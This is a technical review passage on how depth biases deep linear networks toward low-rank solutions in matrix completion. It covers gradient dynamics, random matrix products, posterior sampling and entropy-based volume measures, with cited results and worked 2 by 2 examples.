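The paper's summary claim that training converges to rank one if and only if the dynamics are coupled therefore holds only in the limit of small α. A two-layer network can also end close to rank one if it starts close to rank one. In the 2 by 2 example, the ratio is 441 when τ = 10/11.

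Coupling at depth two depends on which entries are observed. In 2024 Bai, Zhao and Zhang described this with a graph that has a node for each row and column and a link for each observed entry. If the links connect all the observed entries, as in the matrix of halves, a two-layer network with a small enough initialization can find a low-rank fit. Shin and Yun prove a bound for the case where only the first column of a 2 by 2 matrix is observed. Because both observed entries use the first column of W_1, training pushes the two rows of W_2 toward alignment. If both entries are 1 and the first column of W_1 starts near zero, the misaligned fraction of each row's squared length is at most about 1.4 times the starting value of ‖W_2‖_F². However, the second column of W_1 never receives a gradient, so the hidden column of W stays near zero and the low-rank fit does not recover the target.

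The same distinction matters for the diagonal example when the starting weights are random. Shin and Yun completed random rank-one 2 by 2 targets from their diagonals with Gaussian starting weights, averaging 300 runs for each setting. Depth two gave rank two at every starting size, while depths three to five approached rank one as the starting size shrank. But reversing the signs of the second row of the last layer and the second column of the first layer flips the signs of both hidden entries of W and leaves its diagonal unchanged. Under a Gaussian start, both versions are equally likely. If the target is the matrix of ones, the average generalisation loss of exact rank-one fits is therefore at least 2, compared with 1 for setting both hidden entries to zero. The low losses in the table's fourth column depend on the off-diagonal entries being positive at the start.

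Shin and Yun found the same trend with depth for unequal and noisy diagonal entries, and with other optimisers, including Adam. Their proof covers only equal diagonal entries, gradient flow and the one family of starting weights.

### The limit of infinite depth

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, study what remains of the dynamics when the number of layers goes to infinity. They divide the end-to-end equation by d, which only slows down time. Its d terms then become an average, and in the limit the multiplier for a pair of singular values is

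(σ_a² − σ_b²) / (2 log(σ_a/σ_b)),

or σ_a² if the two are equal. Each singular value follows dσ_r/dt = −σ_r² · u_r^T G v_r. No individual layers exist in this limit, but the equation for W still makes sense, and the researchers simulate it by updating the singular values and vectors directly.

They used it to complete 20 by 20 matrices from their diagonals, which a matrix of any rank from 1 to 20 can fit perfectly. They ran about 300 simulations each at depth three, depth ten and infinite depth, starting W with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation 0.001. They measured effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1, so it equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The histogram for depth three shows a strong bias toward low effective rank. The histograms for depth ten and infinite depth are nearly identical and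 concentrate near rank one. Beyond about ten layers, extra depth makes little difference in this task. The exponent in the singular-value law is already 1.8 at depth ten, compared with 2 in the limit.

Drawing W directly gives every depth the same starting distribution, so starting size cannot explain the differences between the histograms. Drawing the layers at random would give a different distribution, although Cohen and colleagues report that this choice did not affect their 2 by 2 results. They fixed the diagonal entries at 0.587 and 1.447 and ran about 3,000 simulations at each of depths 5, 10, 20 and infinity. The endpoints gathered along the curve of rank-one completions, more tightly at greater depth, and were densest where both hidden entries were near 0.92 or both near −0.92. Every completion on the curve has rank one, so rank cannot explain why the endpoints were densest in those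 two places. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to volume. When the top-right entry was also given, only one rank-one completion existed, and all 1,000 infinite-depth runs converged to it.

### Training on a few entries first

All of these runs start with weights near zero. A network that has already trained on other data starts the next task with large weights, and may then generalise worse than a new network trained on the same final data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

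Kleinman and colleagues tested two kinds of first stage. In one, the network trained on 1,000 of the 1,500 revealed entries before receiving the rest. In the other, it trained on a rank-10 matrix before switching to the rank-5 target, with 2,000 entries revealed from each. The second stage always lasted 30,000 passes through the data. A long enough first stage increased the error at depths two and three compared with a network trained from scratch, and the increase was larger at depth three. The first stage did not affect the error at depth one.

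The relative measure makes the deeper network look worse than it is. In the second experiment, networks trained from scratch had errors of 0.053 at depth two and 0.0001 at depth three. If pre-training raised the depth-three error tenfold, it would still be about one-fiftieth of the error of the two-layer network trained from scratch.

Further runs at depth three suggest that the harm comes from directions learned in the first task but not needed in the second. Pre-training on a matrix of rank 2 or 5 did no harm, and neither did switching from rank 10 within the first 10,000 passes, before the network had learned many directions. After later switches, W kept more than five sizeable singular values. With 4,000 entries, there was enough data to remove the extra directions, and W ended at rank five regardless of when the switch took place.

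Shin and Yun found that depth protects against this loss. They trained networks of depth two to five on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix of the same size, added 1,000 more entries, and continued training. The two-layer networks ended with clearly higher rank and error than new networks trained on all 3,000 entries, but the gap was much smaller for deeper networks. Shin and Yun point out that they trained each stage until the training loss fell below a threshold, whereas Kleinman and colleagues used a fixed number of passes and reported relative errors. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so the effect of depth on relative harm is unsettled.

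The diagonal example shows how the damage arises in a two-layer network. Suppose the target is the matrix of ones and both layers start at a small multiple of the identity. Training on the diagonal alone ends with W equal to the identity. When the top-right entry is then added to the training data, the one entry still hidden should be 1. But raising the top-right entry also raises the diagonal entries above 1, and correcting them lowers the hidden entry below zero. Shin and Yun prove that it stays negative for the rest of training. Integrating the equations numerically gives it a final value of about −0.035, and W has singular values of 1.61 and 0.64. If a two-layer network instead trains on all three entries from a small initialization, the hidden entry ends close to 1.

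The loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2w*t), where w* is the diagonal value. This is the lazy regime again, with weights made large by earlier training. The theorem also gives a lower bound of 1 + e^(−8b/w*) on the stable rank of W, ‖W‖_F²/σ_1², where b is the newly revealed entry. For b = w*, the bound is 1.0003, barely above the trivial bound of 1, although the actual value is 1.16. For b = w*/10, the bound is 1.45.

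A second theorem covers larger two-layer networks that resume training with a small enough loss. In one 100 by 100 example with a rank-one target, the stable rank of each layer never falls below 94. The target is extreme because its hidden entries grow as powers of roughly 100 with distance from the diagonal.

Decoupling cannot explain the experiment with 2,000 random entries, because that many entries almost certainly connect all the rows and columns of a 100 by 100 matrix. The lazy regime is a more plausible explanation. Deeper networks seem to benefit mainly from ending the first stage at lower rank. If every layer starts at a multiple of the identity, a deep network also fits the diagonal with the identity matrix and starts the second stage with the same high-rank W.

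### What extra layers cost

Gradient descent takes longer to escape from a small start in deeper networks. While the error is roughly constant, the time a singular value needs to grow from σ_0 to its final size is proportional to log(1/σ_0) at depth two and to σ_0^−(1−2/d) at depth three or more. Starting W a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount to this time at depth two, but multiplies it by 10 at depth three and by 32 at depth four. In the 2 by 2 example, the same change in starting size reduces σ_2 from 0.10 to 0.00035 at depth three and from 0.020 to 0.000024 at depth four. Shin and Yun left the smallest starting size out of their gradient descent check because the computation would have taken too long.

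The delay comes from vanishing gradients. If every layer scales a direction by 0.1, the other layers multiply each layer's gradient along it by 0.1 at depth two, 0.001 at depth four and 10^−9 at depth ten. The gradient shrinks less if each layer's scale is increased with depth to keep the starting product at 0.001. The factor is then 0.032 at depth two and never falls below 0.001. When all weights are zero, the gradient is zero at any depth of two or more. A two-layer network can still have directions of negative curvature there, but with three or more layers the second derivatives are also zero.

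A stronger preference for low rank can also lead gradient descent to a solution of lower rank than the target. When the target in the diagonal example is the identity, moving from two layers to three raises the generalisation loss from 0.04 to 0.81 (last column of the table). The training loss is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference.

Observing one more entry does not necessarily help. If the data also include the identity's bottom-left entry, which is 0, the problem becomes Razin and Cohen's completion problem with its columns swapped. The remaining entry can then grow without limit, even though its true value is 0.

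## Random sampling in deep networks

Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check does no better than chance on the unseen directions when a network of fixed depth becomes very wide. Adding layers at a fixed width has the opposite effect, because a long product of random matrices, once rescaled, is nearly rank one. Most draws from the prior therefore have the structure of a rank-one target even before they are checked against the data.

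### Why long random products are nearly rank one

Let every layer be a k by k matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The distribution of such a matrix is unchanged by rotation, so the matrix multiplies the length of any fixed unit vector by a random factor √(χ²_k/k), where χ²_k is the sum of squares of k independent standard Gaussians. After d layers, the logarithm of the vector's length is a sum of d independent terms with the same distribution. For large d, the law of large numbers implies that this sum is close to d times the expected value of one term.

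If a second vector, perpendicular to the first, passes through the same layers, the area the two vectors span is the length of the first image times the length of the part of the second image perpendicular to it. That part has k − 1 dimensions available instead of k, so each layer multiplies its length by √(χ²_{k−1}/k), which is smaller on average than the first vector's factor. The length of the first image grows like the largest singular value σ_1 and the area grows like σ_1σ_2, so σ_2 grows more slowly than σ_1. A third vector has k − 2 dimensions left, and so on.

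The average growth rates are called Lyapunov exponents, λ_i = (1/d) log σ_i. As d increases, they approach the constants

μ_i = ½ [log(2/k) + ψ((k − i + 1)/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, trace these limits to Newman (1986), in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*. According to *Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices* (2014), Newman's argument that the exponents settle to fixed values works for any distribution of matrices that rotations leave unchanged, provided the exponents have finite means.

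The gap μ_1 − μ_2 determines how fast the product approaches rank one. At width 2 it equals log 2, so the second singular value typically halves relative to the first with each layer. The formula gives these rates:

| Width k | Change in σ_2/σ_1 per layer | Layers for a hundredfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.50 | 7 |
| 5 | × 0.87 | 33 |
| 10 | × 0.94 | 79 |
| 100 | × 0.995 | 907 |

For large k the gap is about 1/(2k), and σ_2/σ_1 falls roughly as exp(−d/(2k)). This ratio is therefore small only when the depth is much greater than the width. An approximate formula in Hanin and Paouris gives a gap of 1/k because it omits a factor of one half that appears in their exact formula.

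The triangle law provides an independent check. Under this law, the values σ_i^(2/d) in wide matrices spread evenly between 0 and 1 as depth increases. The largest two then differ by about 1/k, and taking half the logarithm of each gives a gap of 1/(2k) again. Isopi and Newman (1992), in *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices*, proved the law for independent entries with a bounded density and a finite fourth moment, so the drift towards low rank does not depend on Gaussian weights.

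Individual draws vary widely around these averages. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) shows that the exponents fluctuate by order 1/√d, so for large k, log(σ_1/σ_2) has a mean of about d/(2k) and a standard deviation of about √(d/k). The mean is therefore only half a standard deviation when depth equals width, and five standard deviations when depth is a hundred times the width. At width 2 and depth 10, a typical ratio σ_2/σ_1 is near 1/1,000, but draws one standard deviation away have ratios of about 1/60,000 and 1/18. Hanin and Paouris prove that, for some constant c, σ_1/σ_2 is at least e^(cd/k) with high probability once d is much larger than k log k.

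The typical product also shrinks as layers are added. Kaiming scaling preserves the average squared length of a vector, but rare large draws account for more and more of that average. At width five, the typical length of a unit vector falls by about 10% per layer, to roughly 0.00002 after 100 layers. Only about one draw in a thousand would leave the vector with length 1 or more, and few draws would match a target of ordinary size. Alexander and colleagues avoid this in their theorem on depth by rescaling each draw so that the product W has Frobenius norm 1.

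### A guarantee for rank-one targets

Their theorem assumes a linear network, Gaussian weights with this normalisation, a target W* of rank one and norm 1, and measurements with RIP of order two and constant δ. It then bounds the posterior probability of a poor fit:

P(L_gen ≥ c ε_train | L_train < ε_train) = O(1/d).

The bound holds at every depth, with hidden constants that depend on the width, the target and the measurements. As depth increases at a fixed width, an accepted draw almost always has a generalisation loss of the same order as the training threshold.

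The proof splits the product into W_d · (W_{d−1} ⋯ W_2) · W_1. The middle factor is a product of d − 2 square Gaussian matrices, so the results of Hanin and Paouris apply. The gap between its top two exponents is at least a third of the gap's limiting value g = μ_1 − μ_2, except with a probability that falls exponentially in d. When this holds, the middle factor is a rank-one matrix plus a remainder whose relative size is at most √(k − 1) e^(−g(d−2)/3).

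The outer layers could spoil this by nearly cancelling the rank-one part while leaving the remainder intact. Write the rank-one part as σ u v^T. The danger is that u is almost perpendicular to the leading input direction of W_d, or that v is almost perpendicular to the leading output direction of W_1. A random direction has an overlap below 1/d with a fixed one with probability of order 1/d, and this is the source of the rate in the theorem. If neither overlap is that small and the outer layers have ordinary sizes, the whole product is a rank-one matrix plus a remainder of relative size at most

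d⁶ √(k − 1) e^(−g(d−2)/3).

The next step is the same as for trained networks. Apart from the small remainder, W − W* has rank at most two, so under RIP of order two, a small training loss implies that W is close to W*. The proof gives the constant c = 2/(1 − δ), but the two losses are averages over different numbers of directions, so c should also include the ratio of measurements to unseen directions, which is 1.5 in the main experiments.

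The argument so far shows that draws that fit the data but generalise badly have a prior probability of order 1/d. This bound is useful only if draws that fit at all do not become equally rare. Alexander and colleagues show that they do not, using symmetry. Rotations do not change the prior, so W is as likely to land near W* as near any other rank-one matrix of norm 1. A finite number M of small balls covers all such matrices, and a deep product is almost certainly in one of them, so it is near W* with a probability of about 1/M or more, whatever the depth. Dividing the two probabilities gives the theorem. M grows as the training threshold ε_train shrinks, so the hidden constant also depends on ε_train, although the paper does not list this dependence.

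The bound is vacuous at realistic depths. For width five, the expression for the remainder stays above 1 until the network has about 890 layers. The bound's rate is also looser than necessary. The argument uses a cutoff of 1/d for the overlaps, but with a cutoff that shrinks exponentially with depth, more slowly than the remainder, the same argument gives an exponentially small failure probability.

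### The matrix of halves with its norm fixed

In the 2 by 2 example, normalisation rules out all but two of the perfect fits. The matrix of halves has norm 1. A perfect fit W(x) has squared norm 3/4 + x², so fixing the norm at 1 leaves only x = 1/2 and x = −1/2. The first fit has rank one, and the second has two equal singular values.

For a single Gaussian matrix, changing the sign of the hidden entry gives an equally likely draw, so the two completions are equally probable and sampling is a coin toss. With more layers the symmetry is gone, and for 2 by 2 layers a short calculation gives the odds. By rotational symmetry, the density of the normalised product depends only on t = 2 det W/‖W‖_F², which is 0 at rank one and ±1 when the singular values are equal. For one Gaussian matrix, t is uniform between −1 and 1. Multiplying by another, with its own value s, replaces t with

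t s / (1 + √(1 − t²) √(1 − s²) cos φ),

where φ is a uniformly random angle. Iterating this gives the posterior for a training threshold of 0.0001:

| Depth | Density at x = −1/2, relative to one matrix | Posterior probability of x near 1/2 | Expected L_gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 99% | 0.01 |

Most of the effect of depth appears with the second layer. It makes equal singular values three times less likely and makes the density unbounded at rank one, because W is close to singular whenever either layer is. Tightening the threshold to one in a million raises the depth-two figure to 95%. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because the measurements lack RIP, but the example achieves good generalisation at depths where the theorem's bound is vacuous.

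The posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so Guess and Check would return the same answers if the hidden entry were −1/2. Its expected generalisation loss would then rise with depth, from 0.50 with one matrix to 0.92 with two and 0.99 with four.

### Sampling with up to ten layers

To test the theorem, Alexander and colleagues ran Guess and Check on 5 by 5 targets of rank one and norm 1, using 15 random measurements and layers of width five. They ran eight trials at each depth from two to ten. In each, they drew a billion weight settings and averaged the generalisation loss over the draws whose training loss was below 0.0035. This average fell with depth and approached the loss of gradient descent, which generalised well at every depth.

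A network of width five and depth ten is far from the regime of the proof. At the growth rates above, ten layers reduce σ_2 only to about a quarter of σ_1. Sampling can still do well because the accepted draws are atypical, as the two-layer case in the table shows.

The threshold is fairly loose. A matrix of zeros has a typical training loss of 0.04 on these problems, so an accepted draw can have almost a tenth of that loss. Long runs of gradient descent have no such cutoff, and a comparison at equal training loss might look different. The researchers also had to start gradient descent from larger weights at greater depth, scaling a standard initialisation by 0.001 up to depth four and by 0.2 at depths nine and ten. They stopped at ten layers because vanishing gradients made training too slow.

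They repeated the experiment with uniformly distributed weights and with measurements of single entries, which do not satisfy RIP. Guess and Check improved with depth in both cases, as Isopi and Newman's version of the triangle law would suggest for uniform weights.

### Low effective rank before training, and without gradients

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) had already proposed in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that depth itself favours low rank, whatever the training method. They conjecture that the deeper a network is, the larger the share of its weight space that maps data to representations of low effective rank, which they measure by the entropy of the normalised singular values.

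They first tested untrained networks. At depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, they drew 4,096 random weight settings with 32 by 32 layers, passed 256 random inputs through each network and computed the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between the outputs. The distribution of effective ranks shifted steadily lower as they added layers, for both Gaussian and uniform weights. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, adding a Gaussian layer never raises the effective rank of the product of the layers.

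These networks are still far from rank one. At width 32, sixteen layers reduce σ_2 relative to σ_1 by only about a fifth. But the triangle law implies that σ_i/σ_1 is roughly (1 − (i − 1)/k)^(d/2), so the seventeenth singular value is only about 0.004 times the first. Depth suppresses the weak directions long before it separates the strongest two, so a network whose depth is comparable to its width tends toward low rank, though not rank one in particular.

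Huh and colleagues then tested whether the preference held with other optimisers. They fitted linear networks of depth one, two, four and eight to a least-squares problem using stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam, L-BFGS (which approximates second derivatives), CMA-ES (an evolutionary search that uses no derivatives) and random search. Deeper networks ended at lower effective rank with every method.

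The random-search result is weaker evidence than it looks because the method took the best of 100,000 draws and, unlike the other five methods, never reached zero training loss. Its low effective rank may simply be that of the prior. CMA-ES is more informative because it fit the data without gradients, but it still moves step by step from a starting point, so it does not sample from the posterior. Low effective rank also does not guarantee low test error.

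The bias could also come from initialization, since products of many random matrices have low effective rank before training. Huh and colleagues initialized networks of every depth from the distribution of a 32-layer product. After gradient descent, shallower networks still had higher effective rank than deeper ones, so the starting rank alone does not explain the effect of depth.

### The norm and the rank of the target

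Theorem 2, the result on depth by Alexander and colleagues, helps Guess and Check in two ways. One is that the prior contains the exact norm of the target, which gradient descent has to recover from the measurements. In the 2 by 2 example, knowing the norm leaves only two of the infinitely many fits, whereas gradient descent on two layers reaches x close to 1/2 without it.

Normalisation may not be essential in practice at moderate depth. Alexander and colleagues also sampled without it, using a looser threshold of 0.01, and generalisation still improved up to depth ten. At width five, ten layers typically shrink a vector to about a third of its starting length, so products with norm near 1 remain common. They become rare in much deeper networks, and no theorem covers this case. An estimate of the target's norm from the data might work as well as the true value, because with suitably scaled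 Gaussian measurements, the norm of the measurement vector is close to that of the target.

The assumption that the target W* has rank one is harder to relax. A long random product tends to rank one whatever the target, so the prior matches a rank-one target only by coincidence. Suppose W* has rank two and the measurements satisfy RIP of order three. Every rank-one matrix then has a training loss of at least (1 − δ)σ_2²/n, where σ_2 is the second singular value of W*. If the threshold is below this value, no exactly rank-one product passes, and Guess and Check needs a draw with two sizeable singular values. At fixed width, the probability of such a draw falls exponentially with depth. The symmetry argument in the proof then fails, because the probability of fitting the data no longer has a lower bound independent of depth.

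Draws that do pass might still generalise. Even when the top two singular values happen to be similar, the third is likely to be much smaller in a deep network wide enough to have one, which would make W nearly rank two. This is a plausible extension of the argument, but the theorem does not establish it. Sampling in this case would also take more draws with every added layer, whereas for rank-one targets the expected number of draws stays bounded.

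Alexander and colleagues tested rank-two targets of norm 1, with 22 measurements of a 5 by 5 matrix and a threshold of 0.01. Guess and Check again improved with depth. Gradient descent generalised less well at the larger depths, where it found matrices of lower effective rank than the target. The researchers attribute this to the small number of measurements.

The training-loss threshold of 0.01 makes the sampling result difficult to interpret. For random measurements of unit length, the best rank-one approximation to the target has an average training loss of σ_2²/25, which is below the threshold whenever σ_2 is less than 0.5. A nearly rank-one product can therefore meet the threshold on those targets. Its generalisation loss would be about equally small, so an improvement with depth does not show that sampling found the target's second singular direction. A tighter threshold would show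 whether it had, but would require many more than a billion draws.

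## How much weight-space volume lies behind each matrix

Guess and Check draws weights at random, so it is more likely to return a matrix W that more weight settings produce. Infinitely many settings produce each W, so comparing matrices requires a way to measure the size of these sets. For example, with two layers of one weight each, the settings with w_2 w_1 = 1 form a hyperbola of infinite length. Counting only balanced settings gives a finite size, as does counting all settings but giving large weights less influence. The two methods can disagree about whether low-rank matrices have larger sets of settings.

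### Entropy on the balanced set

Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, count balanced settings in networks whose d layers are all k by k. Write W = U Σ V^T, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values and U and V contain the singular vectors. The balanced settings that produce W are then

W_j = Q_j Σ^(1/d) Q_{j−1}^T,

with Q_d = U and Q_0 = V. The other d − 1 matrices Q_j can be any orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), since they cancel in the product. Orthogonal matrices cannot grow without limit, so these settings form a set of finite volume. Menon and Yu define the entropy S(W) as the logarithm of that volume and prove that, for positive and distinct singular values,

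S(W) = (d − 1) log c_k + ½ Σ_{a<b} log[(σ_a² − σ_b²) / (σ_a^(2/d) − σ_b^(2/d))].

The constant c_k is the volume of the set of k by k orthogonal matrices. When two singular values are equal, the fraction takes its limiting value, d σ^(2−2/d). In the end-to-end equation, the same fraction multiplies the gradient component that pairs two different singular directions.

For a 2 by 2 matrix and two layers, the fraction is σ_1 + σ_2, so the volume is proportional to √(σ_1 + σ_2). A direct calculation confirms this. As Q_1 rotates through a full turn, the weights move around a circle centred at zero with radius √(2(σ_1 + σ_2)), the square root of the sum of squared weights. Reflections give a second circle of the same size.

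Low-rank matrices therefore have the smallest entropy for a given Frobenius norm. If the norm is 1, two equal singular values of 0.707 give 19% more volume than singular values close to 1 and 0, while unequal values of 0.894 and 0.447 give 16% more. The advantage of equal values over near-rank-one matrices grows with depth, reaching 54% at depth four and a factor of 2.3 at depth ten.

In the matrix of halves with one hidden entry x, the correct completion, x = 1/2, has the smallest balanced volume of all perfect fits at depth two. At that depth, the volume depends only on the nuclear norm and increases with it. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1/2 and grows without limit as x moves away. If gradient descent were biased toward matrices with high entropy in this sense, it would get the example wrong.

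### The proposal that low rank means high volume

Cohen and colleagues propose that under small initialisation, the low-rank bias of gradient descent is a bias towards high volume, but they define volume differently. They measure the volume of a small region of matrices by taking the distance between two nearby matrices to be the size of the smallest change in balanced weights that turns one into the other. If the end-to-end equation multiplies the gradient along some direction by μ, a weight change of size ε changes W by √μ ε in that direction. Where μ is small, a slight change in W requires a large change in the weights, so the region around W has a large volume.

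The volume of a region relative to its ordinary size is the product of 1/√μ over all pairs of singular directions. For 2 by 2 matrices and two layers, this is proportional to

1 / (√(σ_1σ_2) (σ_1 + σ_2)),

which grows without limit as σ_2 approaches zero. Near a rank-one matrix, the density grows like σ_2^−(1−1/d) at depth d, and faster than 1/σ_2 at infinite depth. At any finite depth, the total volume near low rank is finite, but depth concentrates it. Narrowing the range of σ_2 from below 0.01 to below 0.00001 leaves about 3% of the volume at depth two and over half at depth ten.

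A preference for low rank alone would add little to earlier accounts, so Cohen and colleagues look for cases where matrices of the same rank have different volumes. When the diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix are both 1, the hidden entries of a rank-one completion are γ and 1/γ. Their infinite-depth formula gives nearly six times as much density near γ = 1 as near γ = 3, measured at the same small distance from each. This fits the clustering of training outcomes around symmetric completions.

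Cohen and colleagues also ran 1,072 simulations at depth 20 in which W started at rank one and had to stay there. Since every possible outcome had the same rank, a preference for low rank cannot explain why the runs clustered at the two completions with the smallest nonzero singular value, where the volume is highest. In a 3 by 3 problem with three hidden entries, no completion has rank one and a two-parameter family has rank two. Most of 500 infinite-depth runs ended near one part of this family. Cohen and colleagues picked a matrix from this cluster and estimated the volume in a small cube around it, leaving out matrices whose smallest singular value was below 0.00001. The volume was larger than around any of 24 other rank-two completions, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

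This comparison favours the cluster for a simpler reason, which is that the alternatives tend to have larger entries. The researchers generated the 24 alternatives by drawing two of the hidden entries with a standard deviation of 10, whereas all three hidden entries of the chosen matrix are below 2 in absolute value. For 3 by 3 matrices at infinite depth, doubling W divides the volume density by 512, so matrices with small entries have a much higher density. A rule that picks the lowest rank and then the smallest norm would also explain the clusters in both 2 by 2 examples. Cohen and colleagues say they are not ready to quantify the relation between volume and training outcomes.

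### Where the volume account falls short

Gradient flow is deterministic after initialization, so it doesn't visit matrices in proportion to their volume. For example, in the problem with two observed ones on the diagonal, if every layer starts at the same small multiple of the identity, W ends at the identity at every depth. Yet the identity has the lowest volume density among the symmetric completions with hidden entries h between −1 and 1. At depth two, the density at h = 0.99 is seven times higher than at the identity.

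That start is unusual, so a claim about typical random starts could still be true. Razin and Cohen's matrix completion problem, with observed entries 1, 1 and 0, is stronger evidence against it. From a start with a positive determinant, gradient flow sends the unobserved entry x to infinity. But among matrices that match the observed entries exactly, the volume density at depth three is highest at x = 0. It falls to 13% of that value at x = 10 and 0.6% at x = 100.

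A defender of the volume account could include matrices that fit the data almost perfectly. The prediction would then depend on how much training error one allows. For example, at x = 100, replacing the observed 0 with 0.01 makes W singular and its volume density infinite. With or without these matrices, the volume for a given W does not depend on where training started, so it cannot explain why the sign of the starting determinant matters.

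The multipliers that slow the growth of small singular values under gradient flow also make volume large near low-rank matrices. Outcomes can therefore cluster where volume is high because W moves slowly there, even though training does no sampling.

### How noise turns volume into a force

If training is noisy, volume can affect W directly. In the 2 by 2 network with two layers, the balanced weight settings that produce a given W lie on circles. A small random step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside it, so repeated steps push the weights towards larger circles, which scales up both layers and therefore W. Random steps that do not change W to first order thus produce a steady drift towards higher entropy.

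Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, study this drift by replacing the loss E with the free energy

F(W) = E(W) − S(W)/β.

A smaller β means more noise. With noise, W follows the end-to-end equation with F in place of the loss. Because F includes the entropy, the entropy acts as a force on the singular values. For two layers and 2 by 2 matrices, it adds σ_i/(β(σ_1 + σ_2)) to the growth rate of σ_i.

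One theorem covers any loss E that is a suitable convex, symmetric function of the singular values alone. The free energy F then has only one equilibrium in the singular values, and there they are all equal. For example, E = ½(σ_1² + σ_2²) is smallest at the zero matrix, but with β = 5 the entropy keeps both singular values at 0.22 at depth two and at 0.32 in the limit of large depth. The equilibrium matrix therefore has full rank, the opposite of a low-rank preference. The theorem does not cover matrix sensing, where the loss also depends on the singular vectors. For the matrix of halves, the free energy has no minimum, because the entropy grows without limit among the perfect fits while the loss stays at zero.

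A minimum of the free energy is not necessarily where a noisy process spends most of its time. Menon and Yu's framework includes a Riemannian Langevin equation, which adds random noise to gradient flow using the distances that Cohen and colleagues use. By the standard theory of such equations, the long-run probability of a region, if one exists, is its volume multiplied by e^(−βF). At depth two, the factor from entropy is √(σ_1 + σ_2), and the combined density is

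e^(−βE) / √(σ_1σ_2(σ_1 + σ_2)).

This still grows without limit near rank one. The entropic force pushes the singular values towards equality, but close to low rank the region volume has a larger effect.

### Noise without balance

The balanced set has a lower dimension than the full weight space. For example, a two-layer network with 2 by 2 weight matrices has eight weights, but its full-rank balanced settings form a five-dimensional set. Independent Gaussian weights are balanced with probability zero, so the volume of the balanced set does not determine what Guess and Check returns.

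Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, instead add noise to all weights. Their Langevin dynamics follow the gradient of the loss plus λ times half the sum of squared weights, and add independent random motion whose strength is set by a temperature T. In the long run, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to

exp(−(loss + ½λ × sum of squared weights)/T).

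This is the same as a posterior with a Gaussian prior of variance T/λ and a smooth penalty on training error instead of Guess and Check's sharp threshold.

The result depends on whether noise or weight decay vanishes first. Taking the temperature T to zero first gives the nuclear norm for two layers, as ordinary weight decay does. Among the weights that produce a given W, balanced ones have the smallest sum of squares. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) also studies this link between regularisation and balance. Portilheiro and colleagues recover Menon and Yu's entropy as a smaller correction in this low-temperature limit.

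As λ goes to zero at a fixed temperature, the volume of weight settings that produce W diverges for every W. Portilheiro and colleagues divide out the common rate of divergence and keep the factor that depends on W. For two single-number layers, this factor is constant, so only the loss favours some products over others. For two square layers, the factor favours low-rank matrices. In the 2 by 2 case, it is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q, which equals 1 divided by the arithmetic–geometric mean of W's singular values.

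The table compares the three measures at depth two for matrices of Frobenius norm 1, relative to the matrix with equal singular values.

| Singular values | Balanced settings behind W | Volume of the region around W | All settings, as λ vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707, 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.894, 0.447 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 1.000, 0.01 | 0.85 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.000, 0.0001 | 0.84 | 100 | 4.8 |

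The preference in the last column is weak, since it grows only with the logarithm of σ_1/σ_2, but it still shows up in simulations. Portilheiro and colleagues ran 2,048 trials of noisy training without weight decay on a fully observed 4 by 4 identity matrix at T = 0.2. The smallest singular values drifted closer to zero than expected from the loss alone, which adds error for this target.

For diagonal networks, long noisy training without weight decay provably approaches the same limit, because training for time t acts like weight decay of strength 1/(2t). The same is conjectured for full linear networks. The theorem assumes a loss that rises in every direction of W, which excludes losses that don't depend on some directions. In the matrix of halves, the density of completions far from x = 1/2 falls only like log|x|/|x|, so its integral is infinite. As λ goes to zero, almost all the probability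 therefore moves to huge values of x, even though the density peaks at rank one.

### Exact posteriors for one output

All these volume calculations assume square layers, but Bayesian results for a fixed Gaussian prior can show what happens as hidden layers become wider than the matrix. In 2022, Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa derived the exact posterior for linear networks with one output, at any depth, width and number of examples, when the network must fit the data perfectly. Their formulas use special functions called Meijer G-functions, but a simpler calculation gives the main idea.

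With one output, W is a single row w. Suppose the weights have Kaiming scaling and there are m′ inputs. Given all layers above the first, w is Gaussian with variance s²/m′ in every coordinate, where s is the length of the row W_d ⋯ W_2. The prior for w is therefore a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in scale. Each of the d − 1 hidden layers multiplies s² by an independent factor χ²_k/k, so log s² has variance about 2(d − 1)/k.

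The n training examples fix n coordinates of w, after a suitable rotation. From n Gaussian numbers one can estimate log s² with a variance of about 2/n. Dividing the prior variance by this gives

λ_post = (d − 1)n/k,

which is Hanin and Zlokapa's effective posterior depth: the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. When the prior variance is small and there are many examples, the posterior estimate of log s² is a weighted average, with weight λ_post/(1 + λ_post) on the data and the rest on the prior. With 100 examples and width 1,000, one hidden layer gives the data a weight of 9%, while 100 hidden layers give it 91%.

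Hanin and Zlokapa prove that an infinitely deep network with a prior chosen without looking at the data has the same posterior as a shallow network whose prior variance was tuned to the data. Depth helps because it leaves the scale uncertain enough for the data to determine it. Depth provides no information about the direction of w in the unseen coordinates.

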